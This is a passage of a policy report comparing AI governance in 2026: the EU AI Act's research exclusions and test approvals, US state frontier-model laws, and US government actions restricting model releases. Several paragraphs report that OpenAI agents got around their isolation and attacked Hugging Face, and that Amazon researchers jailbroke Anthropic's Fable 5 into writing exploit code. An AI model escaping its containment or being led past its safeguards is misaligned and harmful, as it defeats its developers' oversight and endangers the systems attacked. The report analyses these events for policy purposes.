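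The domestic rules also have a political purpose. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that controlling information was a central goal of China's early rules on algorithms and generative AI. According to CSET, the ethics committees in the 2025 draft check that AI neither endangers lives nor undermines the social order led by the Communist Party. A committee could refuse a persuasive chatbot for either reason, and "public order" in the 2023 measures is broad enough to cover both.

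Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, doubted in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules restrict companies very much. She argued that they give the Chinese public little protection and mainly help the industry, by signalling what the government wants and coordinating the people who carry it out. The AI ethics measures of 2026 came after her paper, but they still rely heavily on companies to review themselves. Her argument would be weaker if the authorities published cases in which a committee had stopped a profitable AI project because it was dangerous.

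## The EU AI Act and US state laws: how far they reach into research

In China, an ethics committee must approve many kinds of AI research before the work begins. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mostly does not apply to research until someone tests the result on the public, sells it or puts it to use. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover some of what the largest developers do before they release a model, but none lets an official refuse permission to build one.

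### What the AI Act leaves out

Article 2 of the Act contains two exclusions for research. The scientific exclusion covers AI systems and models developed and used only for scientific research, such as a model that a biology laboratory builds and uses solely to predict the shapes of proteins. The pre-market exclusion covers research, testing and development on any system or model until its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. This includes work on commercial products, so it helps companies as much as universities. The preamble, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 25 No application to scientific research and development*, bases both exclusions on the need to support innovation and respect the freedom of science.

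A model loses the scientific exclusion once it has another purpose, for example when the laboratory licenses it to a drug company. The exclusion also does not cover a commercial chatbot just because scientists use it, according to the same part of the preamble on the AI Act Explorer, a website that reproduces the law. The pre-market exclusion explicitly does not cover "testing in real world conditions", according to the copy of Article 2 kept by AGORA, a database of AI laws.

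The pre-market exclusion also ends when a developer starts using its own system, so the Act can apply before any customer sees it. Under the Act, a system goes into service when its maker supplies it to a first user or starts using it for its intended purpose.

This may change little for frontier developers. The heaviest duties for AI systems apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as hiring, and an agent that writes a company's own software isn't on the list. The duties for general-purpose models apply only if the model is placed on the market. The preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product for others and do not affect people's rights. But it also says that the obligations for models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models, should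 always apply. These two statements are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear whether the Act covers a powerful model used only inside the company.

### Permission to test on the public

A real-world test is a temporary trial of a system, for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. Article 60 sets the conditions for testing high-risk systems this way. It originally covered the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, marking exams, judging creditworthiness and controlling borders. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments adopted in July, extended it to AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. Each country may now decide whether to allow such tests for cars, aircraft and machinery under its own framework.

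AI Act Explorer's *Article 60* gives the amended conditions. Together with the Act's rules on supervision, they work like this:

1. The developer writes a plan that sets out the aims, methods, place, participants, length and monitoring of the test. It sends the plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product rules, in the country where the test will take place.
2. The authority decides whether to approve the test and the plan. If it has not answered after 30 days, the Act treats both as approved. Where national law does not recognise approval by silence, the developer must wait for an actual authorisation.
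3. The developer registers the test in an EU database. Tests for policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.
4. The developer obtains informed consent from the people on whom it will test the system.
5. The test runs under qualified supervision for up to six months. The developer can extend it by another six if it notifies the authority and explains why. It must be able to reverse or disregard anything the system decides.
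6. After a serious incident, the developer must report what happened and reduce the danger immediately or suspend the test. The authority can inspect without warning, order changes, and suspend or end a test that breaks the conditions.

Under the 30-day rule, a plan is approved if the authority doesn't respond in time. Congress chose the same default for new drugs in 1938. Some countries may not accept approval by silence, so where authorities are understaffed, a plan could go ahead in one country and be delayed in another.

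The AI Act requires participants in real-world tests to agree freely and in advance, after learning the test's nature and aims and any inconvenience to them, according to Springlex's *Article 61 Informed consent to participate in testing in real world conditions* (2024). They may leave at any time without giving a reason. They must also be told how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the article. An American review board may waive consent when a study carries minimal risk, but the AI Act makes an exception only for law enforcement, where asking for consent would defeat the purpose of the test. Even then, the test must not harm participants, and the developer must delete their data afterwards.

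These rules apply only to the listed uses and products. If a university in an EU country repeated the Zurich experiment on Reddit, it would probably not need approval under Article 60, because changing people's opinions is not on the list unless the system is meant to influence an election or referendum. OpenAI's test of July 2026 would not have needed approval either, because attacking software is not on the list and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents inside an isolated environment.

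Article 60 protects the people in a test, but it was never meant as a general check on dangerous research, which helps to explain the gap. According to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, legislators wanted to speed up the development and sale of high-risk systems by giving developers a way to test them.

### Supervised test environments

A developer can also test a system in a regulatory sandbox, where an authority supervises its development, training and testing for a limited time before it goes on sale. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, which can include real-world tests. A developer that follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoids fines under the Act but must still pay for any damage it causes. The authority can suspend the testing if it finds a significant risk that cannot be reduced.

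Joining a sandbox is voluntary, so developers can avoid its supervision by staying out. Under the 2026 amendments, every EU country must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other countries. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, may open another sandbox for systems that a company builds on its own model. Smaller companies get priority there.

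### Notice of a large training run

The Act comes closest to research when a company trains a very large model. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. According to the preamble, developers reserve computing power in advance, so they can usually tell before training ends whether a model will reach the threshold.

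The company only has to notify the Commission and may continue training without waiting for a reply. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk if it considers the model just as capable. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a May 2026 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that three models had exceeded 10^26 operations and about fifteen more had exceeded 10^25.

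Companies with such models must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The details are in a voluntary code of practice. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal. A company can lose its European market as a result, but neither power stops a training run.

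The duty to notify falls on providers, and the Act applies to those who place a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A company that trained a model in Texas purely for its own use there would therefore have a strong argument that it does not have to notify the EU.

### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The European Union postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards were late and many countries had not yet set up enforcement bodies. It did not postpone Article 60 or the duties for general-purpose models.

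| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including notice of training above 10^25 operations |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including approval of real-world tests, and the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for national sandboxes, originally 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring, originally 2 August 2026 |
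| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, originally 2 August 2027 |

### One system at three stages

Suppose computer scientists at a European university build software that ranks job applicants. It is risky because it could learn to reject women or older people, and people might not notice for years.

The AI Act imposes no duties on university researchers while they build software to screen applications and test it on old ones, even if it turns out to be badly biased. Data protection law and the university's own ethics rules still apply.

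Researchers who have built a system that ranks job applicants may want to test it on real vacancies at a local company. The EU AI Act requires them to write a testing plan, register the test in the EU database and get each applicant's consent. They also need approval from the market surveillance authority, which they can assume they have if it doesn't reply within 30 days. Someone must be able to overrule the system's ranking, and the test must end after six months unless the researchers extend it.

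Finally, they start a company and sell the software. From 2 December 2027 the company must manage the risks, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, make human oversight possible and meet standards for accuracy and security. Before the sale it must confirm that the software meets these requirements and register it. Afterwards it must monitor how the software performs and report serious incidents.

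For hiring software, the company itself confirms that the product complies with the law. The test is therefore the only stage that needs an official's approval, and a company that wanted to avoid officials could skip it and go straight to a sale.

The postponement makes this odder. If the company sells the software in March 2027, the high-risk duties do not apply, and it can keep selling the same version after December without meeting them as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A test on real applicants in March would apparently still need approval. The amendments do not settle whether Article 60 would apply to that test, and the researchers might argue that it would not, since the rules that classify systems as high-risk also start in December 2027.

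### SB 1047 and duties before training

California came close to regulating a much earlier stage. Senate Bill 1047, written by Senator Scott Wiener, passed the state legislature in August 2024. It covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, and expensive modified versions of those models.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure the developer could shut everything down, including the training run, and write a safety protocol. The developer would also have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed and send a copy to the state's attorney general. After training, the developer could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or enable critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The same test would have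 applied to internal use, except for training and reasonable evaluation.

SB 1047 would have let a developer that met these duties start training without anyone's approval, so it was not a licensing law. But the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, 10 percent would have been about $10 million.

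The shutdown duty was among the most disputed parts of SB 1047. CSIS reports that the EU AI Act's negotiators never considered a similar duty, and that none of the later state bills it examined includes one. SB 1047 would also have required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not the model handled sensitive data or made critical decisions. Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on better evidence and commissioned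 a group of experts to advise on them.

Newsom's argument about size has merit, but it does not explain why he signed Senate Bill 53 in September 2025. That law uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies its main duties only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does not cover a small, specialised and dangerous model either. The more important difference between the two bills was probably the burden on developers. CSIS concludes that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that became law were modest and resembled what companies already did.

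### The three laws that passed

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. Illinois followed with Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). All three states now use the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The table draws partly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

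| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | In force from 1 January 2027, with some duties a year later |
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
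| Revenue threshold for the main duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The three enacted laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when people are in imminent danger.

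Amendments weakened New York's law. The June 2025 version would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. An early version also required outside assessments. The amended law follows California's template, which does not ban the release of such models.

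The template centres on a safety framework, a public document in which a large developer explains how it will identify and reduce catastrophic risks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as foreseeable risks that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only cases where the model does so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

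The framework must cover internal use, including the danger that a model will get around the company's oversight. In Illinois, a large developer must also send the state's emergency management agency a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California has a similar rule. The public cannot see the Illinois summaries, and the state must restrict access to officials with a specific need to know.

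### Whether reporting restrains research

Supporters of these laws can argue that they restrain research without requiring a licence, because a company that has to assess internal use and describe the results to the state will find it harder to ignore a danger. Under the Illinois statute, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same penalties as one that fails to publish it, so a promise in the framework to stop using a model that passes some danger level becomes enforceable. The statute also bans false statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who work on these risks from retaliation if they report violations to the authorities. From 2028, an independent auditor will check each large developer's compliance every year.

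Critics can correctly reply that these laws give nobody the power to block dangerous work. A developer writes its own framework and decides what would count as too dangerous. It can change a promise that becomes inconvenient, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. This arrangement also gives developers a reason to promise little. The Illinois auditor reports on whether the developer has complied with the law, not on whether its models are safe enough to use. Officials who receive an alarming summary can pass on their concerns, but the law gives them no procedure for suspending the work.

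From 1 January 2027, no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This is weaker than a licence, because the statement mostly contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and the law does not mention any power to reject it. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

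The critics are therefore right about formal power, but the supporters have a point about the framework, because a company that makes specific promises could be penalized for breaking them, and its own staff might provide the evidence. How much this restrains research depends on how specific the promises are, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with a training run that cost over $100 million. SB 1047 would have set a minimum standard that companies could not rewrite and created a way to seek a court order. Some federal bills would go further and require official approval.

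SB 53 was already in force at the time of the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, but it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report the attack as a critical safety incident. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale, and nobody was hurt. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents did get around their isolation, and the company was testing their hacking rather than trying to provoke deception. Lawyers could still argue over whether the agents had deceived anyone and how much the risk had grown.

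The duty to assess internal use fits the incident better because it specifically covers the danger of models getting around oversight. But only about two months passed between the agents' first message and the attack, so a summary sent every three months could easily have arrived after the break-in.

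## The United States in 2026: official control over model releases without a licensing law

No federal statute requires developers to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But in 2026 the Trump administration took two of Anthropic's models out of use for more than two weeks, held back one of OpenAI's and reportedly rejected or pulled back others. It used an export rule, private requests and a testing programme that it called voluntary.

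### From Mythos to an executive order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered it only to selected organisations, for defensive use, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

President Trump began his term promising to free AI from government constraints. By early May, his White House was preparing to act as a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on 21 May, but the plan was dropped hours beforehand because a top adviser and some technology executives objected, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

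He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up the following arrangement:

1. The NSA and other agencies develop a classified test of how capable AI models are in cybersecurity. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
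2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The order sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part. It also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. In a social media post, the White House said it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026).

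As written, this was about as mild as the NSA's review of cryptography papers in the 1980s. But the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves every power federal agencies already have by law, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had already spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic test Fable's safeguards.

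Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about this, according to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*.

On Friday 12 June, government officials contacted Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both models or face licensing restrictions, according to an anonymous source quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. A formal letter at 5:21 p.m. required Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

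According to Reuters, which saw a copy of the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He did not describe the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. It adds that recalling every developer's models over such findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments."

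Anthropic later tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. If these results are right, the order did little to keep that ability from attackers, who could have used a model that was still available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but dozens of cybersecurity leaders also questioned the government's concerns, according to eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026).

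The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 without a licence. On 30 June he removed the licence requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again the next day, after 18 full days offline.

Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests to the main model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, had found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

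### How an export control can act as withheld approval

Export controls normally apply to goods, software or technical information that leaves the country. The Commerce Department can also tell a single company by private letter that a particular export now needs a licence. It has often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was far broader, since it covered every foreign national in the world.

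US law also treats some transfers inside the country as exports, which officials call deemed exports. If an American company gives controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California, the law may count this as sending it to that person's home country. The June letter applied this idea to a model's answers, so a licence would have had to cover a French tourist who asked Fable 5 a question in New York.

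The letter did not forbid the sale of either model, and the department could have issued a licence the same evening or refused one for years. Until it acted, Anthropic risked breaking the law every time it gave an answer to a user whose nationality it did not know. In effect, the department was withholding approval, and Americans lost access to the models too, although the rule was about foreigners.

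Anthropic was also in a worse position than the scientists who waited for decisions on virus experiments. Those scientists at least had a list of the questions the committee would ask. The Commerce Department had not published any test a model had to pass, so Anthropic had to work out in private meetings what would satisfy the officials.

It is doubtful whether a court would accept this use of export law, and an Anthropic customer sued over it on 23 June. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had advised companies since 2009 that using software remotely was not an export. Unlike the June letter, China's draft export rules of October exempt remote use.

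### Foreign staff and work inside Anthropic

The June order also covered Anthropic's employees. Anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States needed a licence to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even at the company's offices in San Francisco.

This part of the order restrained research most clearly. For two weeks, foreign employees could not legally test Anthropic's two most capable released models or use them to write code and run experiments. They could still use the older models, and the order did not stop the company from training new ones.

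The government's legal case was also strongest for employees who work directly with the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether customers receive any controlled technology when they only read a model's answers, but access to the weights probably does count as a release of technology. A narrower order covering only the weights would therefore have been easier to defend in court, and it would have restricted research without affecting customers.

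Lutnick's letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5 but did not mention Fable 5, the version with more safeguards. For the next four days, those employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence but apparently still needed one for Fable 5.

Anthropic did not disclose in either statement how many employees lost access or what work this delayed. The order may have slowed the repair that officials wanted, because a foreign specialist would have needed a licence to test the new classifier on Fable 5. Mayer Brown warned that, on a broad reading of the government's reasoning, any AI company might need licences for foreign employees who develop or maintain its systems, wherever they work.

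### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

On 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, Lutnick discussed OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6, with the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, and denied that its approach had suddenly become stricter.

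OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but on 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. O'Brien (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the administration approved these customers. OpenAI said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Altman called the limited launch "bad news", and the company said that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

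The administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview. It had sent OpenAI no public order, and no threat of a penalty has been reported. OpenAI still had a good reason to comply, because the Commerce Department had just shut down the best models of OpenAI's main competitor in an afternoon.

The government also began to decide who could use the most dangerous models. CNBC reported on 17 July that Anthropic now needed government approval for the list of partners in its Glasswing programme, as did OpenAI for a similar programme called Daybreak. The companies had previously chosen the partners themselves. The White House described participation as voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disagreed (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

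### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies to go over the finished framework for testing AI models. The companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026), but the administration did not plan to publish it. Only companies that chose to take part would learn the details (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

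The secrecy makes it hard for a developer to stay out of the framework. Reddy argued in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that because the test is classified, a company can learn whether its model is covered only by approaching the government. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, so companies that cooperate may gain a market advantage. Reddy thought it unlikely, after what had happened to Anthropic in June, that companies would make the framework irrelevant by declining to take part.

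Smaller developers were unhappy with the arrangement. Large companies can send staff to Washington to find out what officials want, but small ones may have to guess. Senate Democrats complained that the administration's approach was "unpredictable", according to *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026).

By late August the NSA had taken a key role in the programme. Its deputy director said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret in October. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

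In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until it was sure that American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5 before its release. If the companies agreed, the request reduced outside safety testing without slowing the models' development.

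### The September accord and the December report

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised to set up "robust internal controls" and to have an independent auditor check that the controls worked. Each would also create a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text left open the possibility of making these steps law later.

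The accord gave officials no new power over releases. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized it as a message to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but said the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was still under discussion.

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". He compared this to a secret regulatory regime and could not fully explain why officials kept it hidden. He thought it had almost certainly influenced Trump's choice of Jay Clayton, who oversees the intelligence agencies, to lead a new task force on superintelligence.

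VandeHei did not name the models, say how many there were or describe what a rejection involved. "Several" might refer mostly to cases that were already public, since officials had pulled back Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and limited GPT-5.6 in June. It might also include models that the companies never announced, in which case the government would have stopped releases without the public learning that the models existed.

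### Is this licensing?

The administration says it does not license AI models. It can point to the disclaimer in the executive order, the voluntary framework and an accord based on self-policing. The NSA also denied in December that it was slowing AI down. But Lutnick wrote on 30 June that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that officials do not approve releases.

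Critics describe the arrangement as licensing without the usual protections. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use it. Congress has not explicitly authorised this, and a company that is refused has no published rules to cite in its defence. Conner wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

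He also worries about favouritism. Officials could approve one company's model and delay its competitor's, or give one political party early access before an election. There is no evidence that either has happened. But the Defense Department had already designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, after a disagreement over how the military could use Claude. Just Security noted that some people therefore suspected that Commerce had singled the company out.

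Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. This position makes its criticism more credible than a demand to be left alone, though a company that already tests its models extensively would also find such a law easier to satisfy than most competitors would.

The case for acting quickly is that a powerful model can do damage within hours of a jailbreak becoming known. Officials who hear of a jailbreak cannot wait for Congress to write a law, and they may not yet know whether the first report covers the whole problem. Mayer Brown, otherwise sceptical of the June order, accepted that there was public evidence for the danger from foreign intelligence services. Conner conceded that the action against Mythos might have been legitimate and that another administration might have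 done the same.

Secrecy can also be justified. Publishing an account of the jailbreak would have helped attackers copy it, and publishing the NSA's test might show foreign governments what the agency can measure. VandeHei, who had revealed the hidden screening, still called the government's work with the companies "smart, proactive thinking".

These arguments justify a short emergency stop and secrecy about one technique, but not secrecy about the general rules. The government could, without helping attackers, publish how long a review may take, who makes the decision and how a company can challenge it. The urgency on 12 June also does not explain why access did not return until 1 July, when Anthropic's tests suggested that ordinary models on sale could do the same things.

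### Effects on customers and companies

Customers bore much of the burden of the June order. Fable 5 became unavailable within days of its launch, and businesses that had started using it had to switch to something else. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to consider whether they needed to check the nationality of people who used AI on their systems. The customer that sued Commerce had employees in Canada.

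The order was meant to protect the country from hackers, but it also took a tool away from some of the government staff who defend against them. Some NSA analysts learned that they could no longer use Mythos, according to Defense One (2026), although the agency may have kept earlier versions. The NSA had been using Mythos Preview since at least April, despite the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, and civilian and defence officials had been testing whether such models could find weaknesses in their own systems.

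Anthropic's reputation seems to have survived the ban well. According to Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026), developers were so impressed by Fable 5 that they measured every new model against it. Anthropic was the first American company to have an AI model banned as a security threat, and the ban may have advertised how capable the model was. Relations with the administration also improved, and one official said that Anthropic had "worked positively with the government". However, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

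The order changed what Anthropic promised the government. When it announced the return of Fable 5, the company said it would give officials expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. It also promised to assign staff to work alongside government testers, set aside computing power for their research and tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic had already tested models with the government for nearly two years, so these promises expanded existing work. But it made them on the day Commerce lifted the controls, when it was in a weak position to offer less.

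Anthropic also began to draft a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores each jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's discovery would have scored low on at least the first criterion. If both sides had agreed on a scale like this beforehand, officials could have used it in June to judge whether they were dealing with an emergency.

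Opponents of the controls worried most about China. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) warned that American companies could be slowed down while their Chinese rivals were not, and cited two evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. Use of open Chinese models was rising sharply, mainly because customers wanted to save money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some officials believed the United States still led by about six months overall. A delay of 12 or 18 days in releasing one model uses up little of that lead, but repeated delays would matter more.

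### How much of this restrained research

Most of these measures restricted who could use a finished model. The table separates that effect from any effect on work inside the company.

| Measure | Who could use the model | Work inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers may give officials up to 30 days of access before partners get the model | No limits, though developers may consult officials while they build a model |
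| Export controls on Anthropic | Nobody outside the company had access for two weeks, and the public had none for 18 days | Foreign staff needed a licence to use the two models |
| Request to OpenAI | Only selected partners could use GPT-5.6 for 12 days | No known effect |
| September accord | No limits | Companies promised internal controls and audits |
| NSA screening | Officials slowed some models and reportedly rejected or pulled back several | Unknown |

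The administration kept GPT-5.6 from the public for 12 days while research continued. No known rule stopped OpenAI from using the model during that time to write software, run experiments or develop the next model. The clearest exception to this freedom to do research is the request that AI companies pause their work on cryptography, if the reports are accurate.

Officials checking releases would have had no reason to examine the OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face, because the company did not intend to release it. The attack happened in the same month that officials cleared GPT-5.6. The executive order lets developers ask about models still under development, but only to find out whether a model will count as covered. It does not cover how a company tests a model or whether the company can contain it.

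Control over releases can still affect research indirectly. Anthropic moved staff and computing power to safeguards and government testing, and a company that cannot sell its best model has less money to train the next one. These effects were small in 2026 because the delays were short. A longer refusal could backfire, because a developer that cannot sell a finished model can still use it for AI research inside the company, where no federal official has to approve the work.

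## Proposals to license or slow AI research by law

In 2026 the Trump administration controlled when some finished models reached the public, but no federal rule covered how developers used them internally. Campaigners, AI companies and members of Congress have proposed broader laws. Some would require permission to train or release a model, while others would slow automated AI research, the use of AI to develop better AI.

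### Who could refuse a developer, and at what stage

ControlAI, a campaign group in London, proposed one of the broadest systems in *A Narrow Path* (2024). It would require three licences:

- A compute licence for anyone who runs a data centre or cloud service capable of more than 10^17 operations per second. The holder would have to check who its customers are and keep track of its chips.
- A training licence for any developer who wants to train a model above a size that the regulator sets. The developer would describe the training run in advance, predict what the model will be able to do, and explain how it could shut the model down.
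- An application licence for anyone who wants to build on a licensed model in a way that adds major new abilities.

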